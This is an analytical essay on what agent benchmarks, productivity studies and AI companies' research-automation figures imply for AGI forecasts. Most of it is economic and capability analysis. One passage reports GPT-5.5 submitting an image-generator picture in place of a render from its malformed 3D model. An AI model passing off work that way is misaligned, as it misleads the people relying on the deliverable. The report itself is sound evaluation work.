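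OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 72.6% for its September model and 65.7% for its predecessor. These appear to be partial-credit scores, so the right comparison is with Opus 4.8's 54.8%, and they don't show that Astra finishes nearly three quarters of the workflows.

### Why one model gets such different scores

Researchers have tested Claude Opus 4.8 on several kinds of work, which makes it possible to compare the tests without changing the model.

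| Test | Standard for success | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Complete a short desktop task | 83.5% |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | Pass individual checkpoints | 54.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0, full completion | Complete the whole workflow | 20.6% |
| Remote Labor Index | Match a freelancer's accepted work | 8.3% |

A forecaster might think AI had nearly mastered office work after seeing only the top row, or had barely started after seeing only the bottom row.

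Length explains part of the drop. The original OSWorld tasks took people about two minutes, while the completion rate fell almost to zero on the longest workflows in *OSWorld 2.0*. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success was flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models finished in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. METR's time horizons describe software work reasonably well, but this result suggests that they don't apply to freelance work in general.

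The kind of work matters more on the Remote Labor Index. An agent that designs a building or edits a video has to look at the result to judge its quality, and models have been weak at this. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator. The picture was supposed to come from a 3D model, but that model was malformed and had no textures.

OSWorld 2.0 also requires agents to keep track of a changing situation. The agents were good at clicking buttons and writing code, but they failed because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task and guessed when they should have asked the user. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes. GDPval avoids most of these problems because its requests are complete and nothing changes while the model works.

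A company can also avoid them by giving an agent a complete request and having an employee check the answer. High scores on GDPval and low scores on whole projects are therefore what we would expect from models that are useful mainly in bounded workflows.

A low score can also result from a deliberately difficult test. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports a best score of 12% across 11 fields, which they chose because they expect AI to be especially valuable there. The score doesn't measure how much of the economy's work AI can do. On the Remote Labor Index, which compares AI's work with a freelancer's, a second freelancer would not score 100% either, because some competent people would do worse work than the first.

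The gap between partial and complete success persists in newer results. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes Agents' Last Exam, a collection of more than 1,000 expert-sourced tasks from 55 professional subfields. On the 122 public tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores an average of 77.4% but passes 45.9% of them.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% of the marks. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index. This is one small organisation judging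 AI by its own standards, but it shows that the model with the best overall test results may still not be good enough to hire.

### Two research projects

Early results from agents in AI research show a similar divide. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and a separate budget for the computing its experiments needed. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

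The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One reviewer called the experimental choices "bizarre", and the other said an agent had concluded from a few failed attempts that no method of that kind could work.

The agents had done the engineering well. They repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and their literature reviews impressed both reviewers. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues had asked 12 collaborators whether the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Nine of the 11 who answered expected that they would, but the agents resolved all but one error.

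The agents had more trouble deciding what was worth doing. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. They also finished with more than half of their model budgets unspent, although neither paper had met its own standard for success.

Two projects are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Narayanan and Kapoor, who forecast slow change, were among the researchers. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways on one of the questions, so the result probably wasn't specific to Claude. Still, both papers were original research for a competitive conference. Much of AI development consists of improving a known measure, and agents already do well at that.

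### From code to released software

Programming is a job in which agents have become very good at one part of the work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compares those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't yet. It measures both commits, which are the saved changes that make up a project's history, and how much finished software resulted.

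Demirer and colleagues found that tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%. On four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app usage did not increase.

Some of the missing output may never have existed, because an agent that saves its work more often produces more commits without producing more software. But review and testing can also fall behind, and a study of one company shows how.

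*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company with a "2x mandate" for AI. The number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to the company's code, rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, and AI wrote about 90% of them. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, so the number with none rose about ninefold. The share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

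Changes written by AI were as likely as others to be accepted, but took about 20% longer from the first human review to acceptance. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a larger study, of 278,790 review conversations, in which code written by AI needed 11.8% more rounds of review. An extra round adds little work for one change, but the company had three times as many changes.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

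If AI speeds up only part of a job, the rest of the job limits the gain. Let s be the share of working time that AI affects, and k the number of times faster that part becomes. Then

overall gain = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose 80% of a ten-hour job becomes ten times faster. Those eight hours shrink to 48 minutes, and the other two hours stay the same. The whole job now takes 2.8 hours, so the worker is about 3.6 times as productive. Even if the eight hours shrank to nothing, the job would still take two hours, so the worker could never be more than five times as productive.

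| Share of the work that AI affects | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

As agents get faster, the share of a job they can do matters more than further speed. If they do half the job, going from 10 to 100 times faster adds little to the overall speedup. At 100 times the speed, raising their share from 95% to 99% triples it.

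We can also use the formula to estimate coding's share of the work behind a release from the GitHub figures. Commits rose to 2.8 times their earlier level and releases to 1.3 times. If commits measure the speed of coding, these figures are consistent with a share of about 36%. In that case, instant coding would raise releases by at most 56% above their earlier level.

Demirer and colleagues describe their results as *weak links* and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, more AI work is useless without more human work, while at high values either can take the other's place. A simple formula with an elasticity of 0.25 is

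output = (0.43 × H^(−3) + 0.57 × A^(−3))^(−1/3)

where H is human effort, A is the work that AI helps with, and both start at 1. The weights 0.43 and 0.57 are chosen here to fit the GitHub figures, so that raising A to 2.8 raises output by 30%. Even unlimited AI work could then raise output by only about a third. The limit is lower than 56% because this formula holds human effort on the other steps fixed, while Amdahl's law lets people spend the time they save on those steps.

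### When one weak task spoils the rest

Both formulas treat a slow step as a delay. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a harsher model, which he named after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Thousands of other parts had worked, but that didn't save the shuttle. In the O-ring model, the value of a product is the quality of every task multiplied together:

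value = full value × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where each q is between 0 and 1. The multiplication resembles the one for compounding errors, but here q can also measure how good a piece of work is, not only whether it succeeded.

In a simple example, a project with ten tasks is worth $1,000 if every task is done perfectly, and that value is multiplied by the quality of each task. An agent does nine tasks at a quality of 0.9, and nobody does the tenth at better than 0.5, so the project is worth about $194. A better model that raises the nine tasks to 0.99 brings it to $457, a gain of $263. The weak tenth task halves the gain, which would have been $526 if that task had been done perfectly.

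This fits the research projects fairly well. The agents ran hundreds of experiments competently, but the reviewers saw little value in them because the agents had chosen the wrong ones to run.

The model also suggests that forecasters shouldn't be too reassured by slow growth. Once nine tasks are at 0.99, raising the tenth from 0.5 to 0.99 nearly doubles the project's value. A company could therefore see little benefit from several generations of agents and then a large benefit from the next. Small economic effects today are compatible with AI being either one skill or ten skills away from doing the job.

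### When companies reorganise the work

Bottleneck models start from a fixed list of tasks, but companies can change the list. When factories first adopted electricity, many replaced the steam engine with one large motor that drove the same belts and shafts, and gained little. The larger gains came decades later, after they put a motor in each machine and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Someone who had applied Amdahl's law to the old factory would have underestimated these gains. The economic historian Paul David made the electrification of factories a standard example of why new technology can take so long to raise productivity.

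The refund desk could change in the same way. An agent that handles one ticket at a time would miss what the employee noticed about the kettles and the warehouse. But the shop could turn the employee's weak-link skill into another bounded task by having software count complaints by warehouse every night.

The company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* also changed the work by sending some software changes through AI review and automatic approval, so they no longer had to wait for a person. This removed a delay, but whether it removed a bottleneck depends on how many serious mistakes the human reviewers used to catch. If they caught many, the new process will lead to software failures that offset the time saved.

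In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that clients were combining skills in new ways and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. This suggests that some clients are redesigning projects rather than paying less for the old ones. But clients with large projects may simply be more likely to ask for AI, and OpenAI benefits from the more optimistic reading.

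Reorganising a company can't remove every bottleneck, either. The developers on GitHub released more software, but app users have limited time to use it.

### General capability as a collection of services

Most of this evidence concerns single agents. A single agent's failure to do a whole job counts against general AI only if general AI has to be a single agent. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, challenged that assumption in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected general capability to come from a growing collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might translate documents, another design circuits, and others would develop and test new services.

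Drexler's argument depends mostly on the services that develop other services. A fixed collection of services, however large, would fail at the first task nobody had foreseen. But if the shop could describe a new problem and automated services could build, train and test an agent for it, the collection could take on new work. Drexler argued that this would provide the benefits of general AI without anyone having to build a single agent with broad goals of its own.

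*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, makes a related proposal about existing agents. It argues that general capability might first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone, and calls this "patchwork AGI". For instance, one agent might plan a financial report, then delegate the search for company filings to a second, the extraction of the figures to a third and the calculations to a fourth. Tomašev and colleagues argue that this is plausible enough for safety researchers to prepare for it, though they don't claim that it will happen. Most current safety methods test one model at a time.

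If either theory is right, the number of bounded agents matters more to the forecasting dispute than the first-step objection implies. But the number alone isn't enough, because a thousand expert systems for a thousand industries would also have been a collection of services, and people had to build every one. Drexler's theory predicts that each new service will need less human work than the last. Tomašev and colleagues' hypothesis depends on agents finding and using one another without a person connecting them.

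Mazeika and colleagues also argue from breadth. A calculator replaced people who did sums, but it couldn't do the jobs they moved to. An AI that could do all current remote work, and hadn't just memorised the test projects, would probably have many of the general skills that let people learn new jobs. This seems right for an AI that did all of it, but applies much less to one that does 15.8%. The index also leaves out projects that involve talking to a client or working in a team, so even a perfect score would leave some doubt.

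### Objections to adding up agents

Dividing work among agents adds the work of passing information between them, and details can be lost at every handover. If the agent that reads the receipts doesn't mention that one was in euros, the agent that fills in the form has no reason to check. The agents in OSWorld 2.0 lost track of constraints even when they did the whole task themselves.

Human organisations manage the same problem with forms, inspections and managers, so it isn't insurmountable. A second agent may also help. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own work and produced better results when a separate critic reviewed it. In the research projects, however, the agents writing the papers didn't change course even though the critics had identified many of the flaws that human reviewers later raised.

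Coordination also can't supply a skill that every member of the group lacks. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, every model scored zero on GDPx's legal tasks, so picking the best model for each task would still give zero. In finance, only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero, so a group that included it could do some financial work that a group of the other models couldn't.

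Drexler's answer would be to develop a service for the missing skill. That works if the skill is something like reading contracts, for which developers can collect examples and score the answers. It works less well if the missing skill is learning on the job or recognising a bad research question, because the services that develop new services may need that skill themselves.

Another objection is that companies will prefer one general agent to a collection of services. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that choose their own actions will outcompete those that only answer requests, because they are more useful and can gather the information they need to improve. An employer who has to divide every project into services might well pay more for an agent that does the dividing. The success of general language models also counts against a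 strict version of Drexler's view, since most of the bounded agents in Pan and colleagues' interviews ran on the same few models.

Drexler argued that people wouldn't need to build general agents, not that they couldn't. A company can also sell one general model as many bounded services, as AI companies largely do now. Cost gives customers a reason to keep some division of labour. On GDPx, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 12% at about $51 per task, and Carbon scored 10.9% at about $16. A firm with thousands of tasks would want to send most of them to the cheaper model.

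A group of agents would show general capability only if it could take on new kinds of work without an engineer to choose and connect the agents each time. The Remote Labor Index could help test this, because it accepts any arrangement of agents and keeps 230 of its projects private. If the same group of agents worked on all those projects, with no changes to the group between them, and did much better than its best member working alone with the same budget, that would be good evidence for the patchwork theory.

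## Whether deployment speeds up AI development

Deploying an agent that only handles refunds could help bring about general AI, even if it is not evidence of how general today's models are. A shop that uses the agent pays an AI company for every request, and the company can spend the money on its next model. The shop's records might also become training data. Inside the AI company, agents with jobs almost as narrow may be writing the code for their successors.

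### Revenue that pays for computing power

AI companies can use customers' money to buy chips for training and experiments. The prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026 for its first public sale of shares made it clearer how much of that money is used this way. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving paying customers took at most 27% of this. Training, research and internal use took at least $5.9 billion, about five times as much as a year earlier. Revenue grew even faster, so computing costs fell from 201% of revenue to 55%, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*.

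More computing power seems to produce better models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses Epoch's data to estimate that a model gains about 6.5 points on Epoch's capabilities index each time its training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), which works out to about 4.5 points per doubling. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025.

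Revenue from deployed agents can buy chips whether the customer is a refund desk or a research institute, so the money helps equally whether the agents are narrow or general. The money can also come from other products. Google has long paid for AI research with advertising revenue, and nobody treats the number of advertisements as a sign of progress toward general AI.

Extra revenue may not speed up research much if an AI company already has plenty of money. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Investors have paid for much of the industry's expansion, though presumably because they expected customers to follow. Some of them get part of the money back. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* notes that Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic and sell it computing power.

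Chips are harder to get than money. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and says its customers want more than it can supply. Customers and researchers also share the same chips, so a surge in new refund agents could take computing power from research before the extra revenue paid for new machines. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that Elon Musk's xAI couldn't make use of its Colossus 1 data centre and was handing it to Anthropic. The transfer helps Anthropic, which has more customers, but doesn't increase the world's supply of chips.

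Anthropic's five largest computing contracts will cost an estimated $103 billion a year on average, more than twice its annualised revenue in the second quarter. If businesses stopped adding agents, the company might have to give up some of that computing capacity, and its research would suffer along with its sales.

### Records of use that become training data

An agent leaves a detailed record of its work, including what the customer asked, which tools it called and whether an employee corrected the result. A developer could train the next model on these records. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI needs real-world feedback. If they are right, the records could matter more to AI development than the revenue from deployment.

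In 2025, the company behind the code editor Cursor retrained the model for Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit, on whether users accepted its suggestions. Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day. The new model learned, among other things, when to suggest nothing. It made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. This shows that Tab improved, but not that the model got better at anything else.

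AI companies often can't train on their customers' records. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking people on its consumer plans to let it train on their chats and coding sessions, including those in Claude Code. The change didn't apply to business customers or to companies that build agents through its API. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default either. Most bounded agents run under terms like these, so the shop's refund records normally wouldn't reach the developer's training data.

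Even with permission, training on the records might not improve a model much. If the refund agent handles 100,000 cases a year and employees correct 2% of them, that yields 2,000 corrections, many of them about the same few mistakes. The other 98,000 cases mostly show the model doing what it could already do, and some contain errors that nobody noticed. Mehta and colleagues also found that practice in one simulated shop helped less with very different work.

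Records can still help indirectly, by showing developers where agents fail and which RL environments to build. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* calls research on data the foundation of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect that developers can keep producing more data for the later stages of training, perhaps with AI systems designing some of the environments. But they found hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the data comes from deployed agents and how much from paid experts.

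### OpenAI's research agents

An AI company can use agents on its own research without waiting for customers. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of model output a day at the prices customers pay. Agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had run for less time in total than people worked. But running time doesn't measure output. For example, four agents that spend an afternoon failing to fix the same bug add two agent-workdays to the total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly says that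 the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

Over six months, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose result was uncertain. Open-ended research probably produces many such tasks, so the published success rates may be most informative about work with clearer outcomes.

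OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Output grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. That share is hard to interpret because OpenAI measured output in tokens, and a decision to abandon a project can fit in one sentence while its code may run to thousands of lines. But OpenAI says separately that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

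The clearest sign of a practical benefit, though a smaller one, comes from OpenAI, where several teams had been holding office hours to help researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

Researchers who get their experiments ready sooner may still have to wait for chips. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure systems, and the computing power allocated to experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Other experiments took up about 85% of the freed computing power. If researchers can fill almost any spare capacity within days, part of the effect of agents that write experiments faster will be a longer queue for chips.

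### Anthropic's automation index

In September, Anthropic introduced the Anthropic R&D Automation Index to try to express its agents' contribution as a single number. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction, while at AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises.

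If a training run slowed down, an engineer at AL3 might tell Claude which logs to read and which fix to try. At AL4, she would ask Claude to find and fix the cause, and watch as it worked. At AL5, Claude would notice the slowdown by itself and deploy a fix without asking anyone.

In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic found no area of the measured work at AL5.

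The company built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and its own models made the ratings. A model might overestimate Claude's contribution to work that an engineer had directed in an unrecorded conversation. If this bias stayed constant, it would affect the level of the index more than its growth. But if employees began to record more of what they asked agents to do, the index could rise faster than actual automation.

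The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much time Claude saves. If the 26% of the work that Claude led had previously taken 26% of the staff's time and now took none, the same staff could do at most about 35% more work (1 / 0.74). The work at AL3 would add to that gain, but supervision would reduce it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

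Other figures from Anthropic are closer to measuring research ability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that within 15 months, models went from reproducing about 20% of the published results in a test called CORE-Bench to nearly all of them. Repeating an experiment is easier than choosing one, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite Anthropic's comparison of research decisions by Claude and by human researchers. Claude models from 2025 made the better decision about 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This is some evidence that agents can do more than carry out other people's plans, although the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' two research projects chose badly when they had to direct six days of work.

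### Whether the loop sustains itself

IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* concludes that there is empirical support for rapid progress toward automated AI research, but that researchers understand much less about how far such automation will speed up AI development. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, try to work this out. They use *self-sustaining acceleration* to mean that AI capabilities grow faster and faster even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed.

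In their basic model, better AI helps researchers raise *algorithmic efficiency*, which means reaching the same capability with less computing power. Higher efficiency leads to better AI, and the cycle repeats. The cycle sustains its own acceleration if

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

A model gains 6.5 index points from 2.7 times as much training compute. This figure applies here because Cunningham and colleagues assume that a rise in efficiency has the same effect as an equal rise in computing power.

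The return to research compares the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort. If doubling research effort doubles efficiency, the return is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, the return is 2 (Ho and Whitfill, 2025, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*). Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, which makes the return 1. A model that is one point better must therefore raise research effort by 1 / 6.5, or about 15%.

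Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9% a point. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them roughly four times as productive in early 2026. Cunningham and colleagues assume that Claude did not raise productivity at all when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, 16 points earlier, and 4^(1/16) is about 1.09. For the gain to reach 15% a point over the same period, Claude would have had to make the staff about nine times as productive.

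A 9% gain would still speed up progress. One extra index point would improve research enough to add about 0.6 of a point (0.09 × 6.5), which would in turn add another 0.3, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 points including the original. Above the threshold, each round would add more than the one before.

The threshold depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. The last column below shows the formula's result for four estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, assuming in each case that research effort triples every year.

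| Growth in efficiency per year | What the estimate covers | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Initial training, largest models | 18% |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a 9% gain would be enough. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower, so the threshold is higher.

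The 9% is just as uncertain. It is an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. If all of the fourfold improvement had come with the last eight points, each of those would have been worth 19%. But the staff probably overestimated their productivity. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported that AI made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would mean 2% to 4% a point. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside check on an Anthropic risk report, warns that such surveys are hard to calibrate. It also criticises the Anthropic report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

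The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. It is more useful for deciding what to measure, such as how much more an AI company's researchers get done with a new model than with the previous one.

### Looking for acceleration in the results

If agents were already speeding up AI research a great deal, models should be improving faster. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before at well-defined tasks, but Anthropic was also spending several times as much on computing, which could explain the speedup. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd similarly thought the large jump to Claude Mythos Preview might have come from an unusual increase in training compute that the company couldn't sustain.

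Naam found slow growth in OpenAI's internal data while researchers' use of agents was rising steeply, which also counts against a fast feedback loop. But improvements in research methods take months to reach a finished model. If the heavy use of agents in 2026 is having a large effect, that effect should be visible in the models of 2027.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a possibility that the loop accelerates narrow capabilities but not broad ones. Improvements to a training program are easy to score, so AI may become superhuman at making them and make training much cheaper. But if judging a legal strategy or running a warehouse depends on data that nobody has, cheaper training won't help much. AI might then improve quickly at mathematics and coding but slowly at most office work.

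Even the narrow acceleration could be brief. If a chip already does half the useful work it theoretically could, for example, agents can at most double its efficiency. But a narrow system might happen to discover something with much wider effects, such as a way for models to learn efficiently on the job. Patel's new short timeline depends on a discovery of that kind.

### AI 2027 and its grades

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI development speeds up almost entirely because AI is used in AI research. In mid-2025, agents are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, though many companies find ways to fit them into their workflows. More specialised agents for coding and research begin to change those professions. By early 2026, the leading AI company makes algorithmic progress 50% faster with its agents than it would without them. In March 2027 it has a cheap superhuman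 coder, and its research runs at about four times the normal speed. By September, an automated researcher has raised this to about 50 times.

The fast forecast thus includes bounded agents in ordinary firms, but they do little to cause the later developments it predicts. The company in the scenario also withholds some of its best models from customers and uses them to develop their successors, so a survey of its customers would miss the models that matter most.

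In February 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that measurable quantities, such as benchmark scores, had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's superhuman coder would arrive about 35 months after publication instead of 23, in March 2028 instead of March 2027.

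Their grades are less informative than they look. Forecasters who expect slower progress could also accept the early part of *AI 2027*, since both sides expected unreliable agents in company workflows. The dates *AI 2027* predicted for the later steps, in which automated coding leads to automated research and then to a very large acceleration, had not yet arrived. Credit for describing the agents of 2025 therefore shouldn't extend to its account of 2027.

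### Christiano's slower takeoff

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in the essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that AI would change the whole economy before it radically improved itself. He reasoned that somebody will build an AI that is mediocre at improving AI before anyone builds one that is excellent at it. Companies will also use somewhat weaker systems for every other kind of valuable work, so the world should already be changing very fast by the time the strongest systems arrive.

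Christiano turned this into a prediction about economic growth. In what he called a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the recent rate. The name "slow" is misleading because such a takeoff would transform ordinary firms earlier than a fast one would.

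There is no sign of growth near 19%. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. If Christiano is right, the explosive stage is probably still years away. But in *AI 2027*, most of the change happens inside a few companies first. If that scenario is right, little change in the wider economy would not show that the explosive stage is far off.

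The two accounts differ mainly over whether AI research is unusually easy to automate. AI companies have some clear advantages because they can test code automatically, don't need a regulator's permission to give an agent more freedom on an internal project, and have staff who know the models better than any customer does. Slow diffusion also weakens Christiano's prediction, though not necessarily his claim about what the weaker systems can do. A hospital that needs five years to approve an agent will show little growth in those years, even if the agent was good enough at the start.

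Christiano's side can reply that AI research also has bottlenecks, including chips and the judgement to choose good experiments. If these hold it back for several years, the hospital has time to catch up.

### How late ordinary firms would show it

Suppose an AI company starts using a new model for its own research in January and releases it in June. The shop's developers rewrite their instructions and tests, and move the refund agent to the new model in December. Researchers survey companies like the shop the following spring and publish the results that autumn. The results would appear more than a year and a half after the company began using the model to help develop its successors. If AI research is accelerating, there could be several newer models by then.

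Even then, the shop's agent could look the same whether or not AI research was accelerating, because the old model already handled most refunds.

Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish more direct measurements: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they split research spending among people, chips and data, and what share of technical advances AI produces. A rise in the share of long research tasks that agents finish without help would also be more informative than a rise in the number of refund agents deployed.

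Ordinary firms would matter much more to AI development if general capability depended on experience that only they can provide. An AI company can simulate a returns desk, but it may never learn how a particular hospital or factory works without putting agents there. If general capability required that kind of knowledge, developers would need firms to let agents do more varied work and to share the records. The terms on which firms let AI companies train on their data would then be a better early sign of progress toward general AI than the number of agents those firms run.

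## How much deployment data should change a forecast

Surveys of ordinary firms may lag more than a year behind the best models, but forecasters still treat deployment as evidence. They disagree about how deployment relates to capability, so the same deployment news can move one forecast by years and leave another almost unchanged.

### Newman's two scenarios

Around the beginning of 2025, the software engineer Steve Newman described the slowest and fastest paths to AGI he could argue for, then looked for early signs that would tell them apart. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, he defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that don't exist yet.

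In the slow scenario, AI becomes very good at self-contained problems with clear answers. People learn to separate these problems from the rest of their work and give them to AI, but the work that remains limits the gain. AI only doubles the speed of the researchers looking for new methods, and commentators are still announcing "the Year of the Agent" well after 2030. In the fast scenario, new methods let models learn from experience and handle messy work, agents become useful across many fields in 2026, and AI takes over most of AI research. Even in this scenario, Newman had trouble imagining AGI before the end of 2028.

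Newman's indicators concern what agents do more than how many there are, because a million refund agents would still fit the slow scenario. He would look for agents that pursue goals for hours on the open internet without falling for scams, users who hand over longer and longer tasks, and adoption by people who haven't rearranged their work to suit the AI. Such adoption would mean that the AI could adapt to a job as a new employee does. If AGI was only a few years away, he expected major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

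Newman assumes that a flexible enough model will get around most obstacles to adoption. He makes an exception for regulation and entrenched interests, which could delay adoption by ordinary firms without slowing AI development. But if firms fail to adopt agents out of inertia, he takes that as a possible sign that the models are still inflexible. He doubts that outsiders will be able to see his most important indicator, which is how much AI speeds up AI research.

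### Forecasting from revenue and coding speed

The AI Futures Project includes deployment in a numerical model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an *automated coder* will arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They had previously relied on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need, so they added two other methods.

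Their preferred method uses *coding uplift*, the number of times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolate the amount above 1:

future uplift − 1 = (present uplift − 1) × 2^(months / doubling time)

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the amount above 1, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The amount above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. An automated coder would therefore arrive around May 2028.

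The forecast date depends heavily on the present uplift, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April, which gives a date of September 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from a METR study, is 1.04, which gives the spring of 2030. The method also assumes that AI will take over the coding tasks that still need a person at about the same rate as it took over earlier ones.

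The revenue method assumes that an AI company's revenue follows the capability of its models. Lifland and colleagues found that revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's capabilities index. They extend this relation and guess how much the leading company will earn when it has an automated coder. They acknowledge that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers. The method treats revenue from refund agents the same as revenue from coding agents, although only coding agents do the work it is supposed to forecast.

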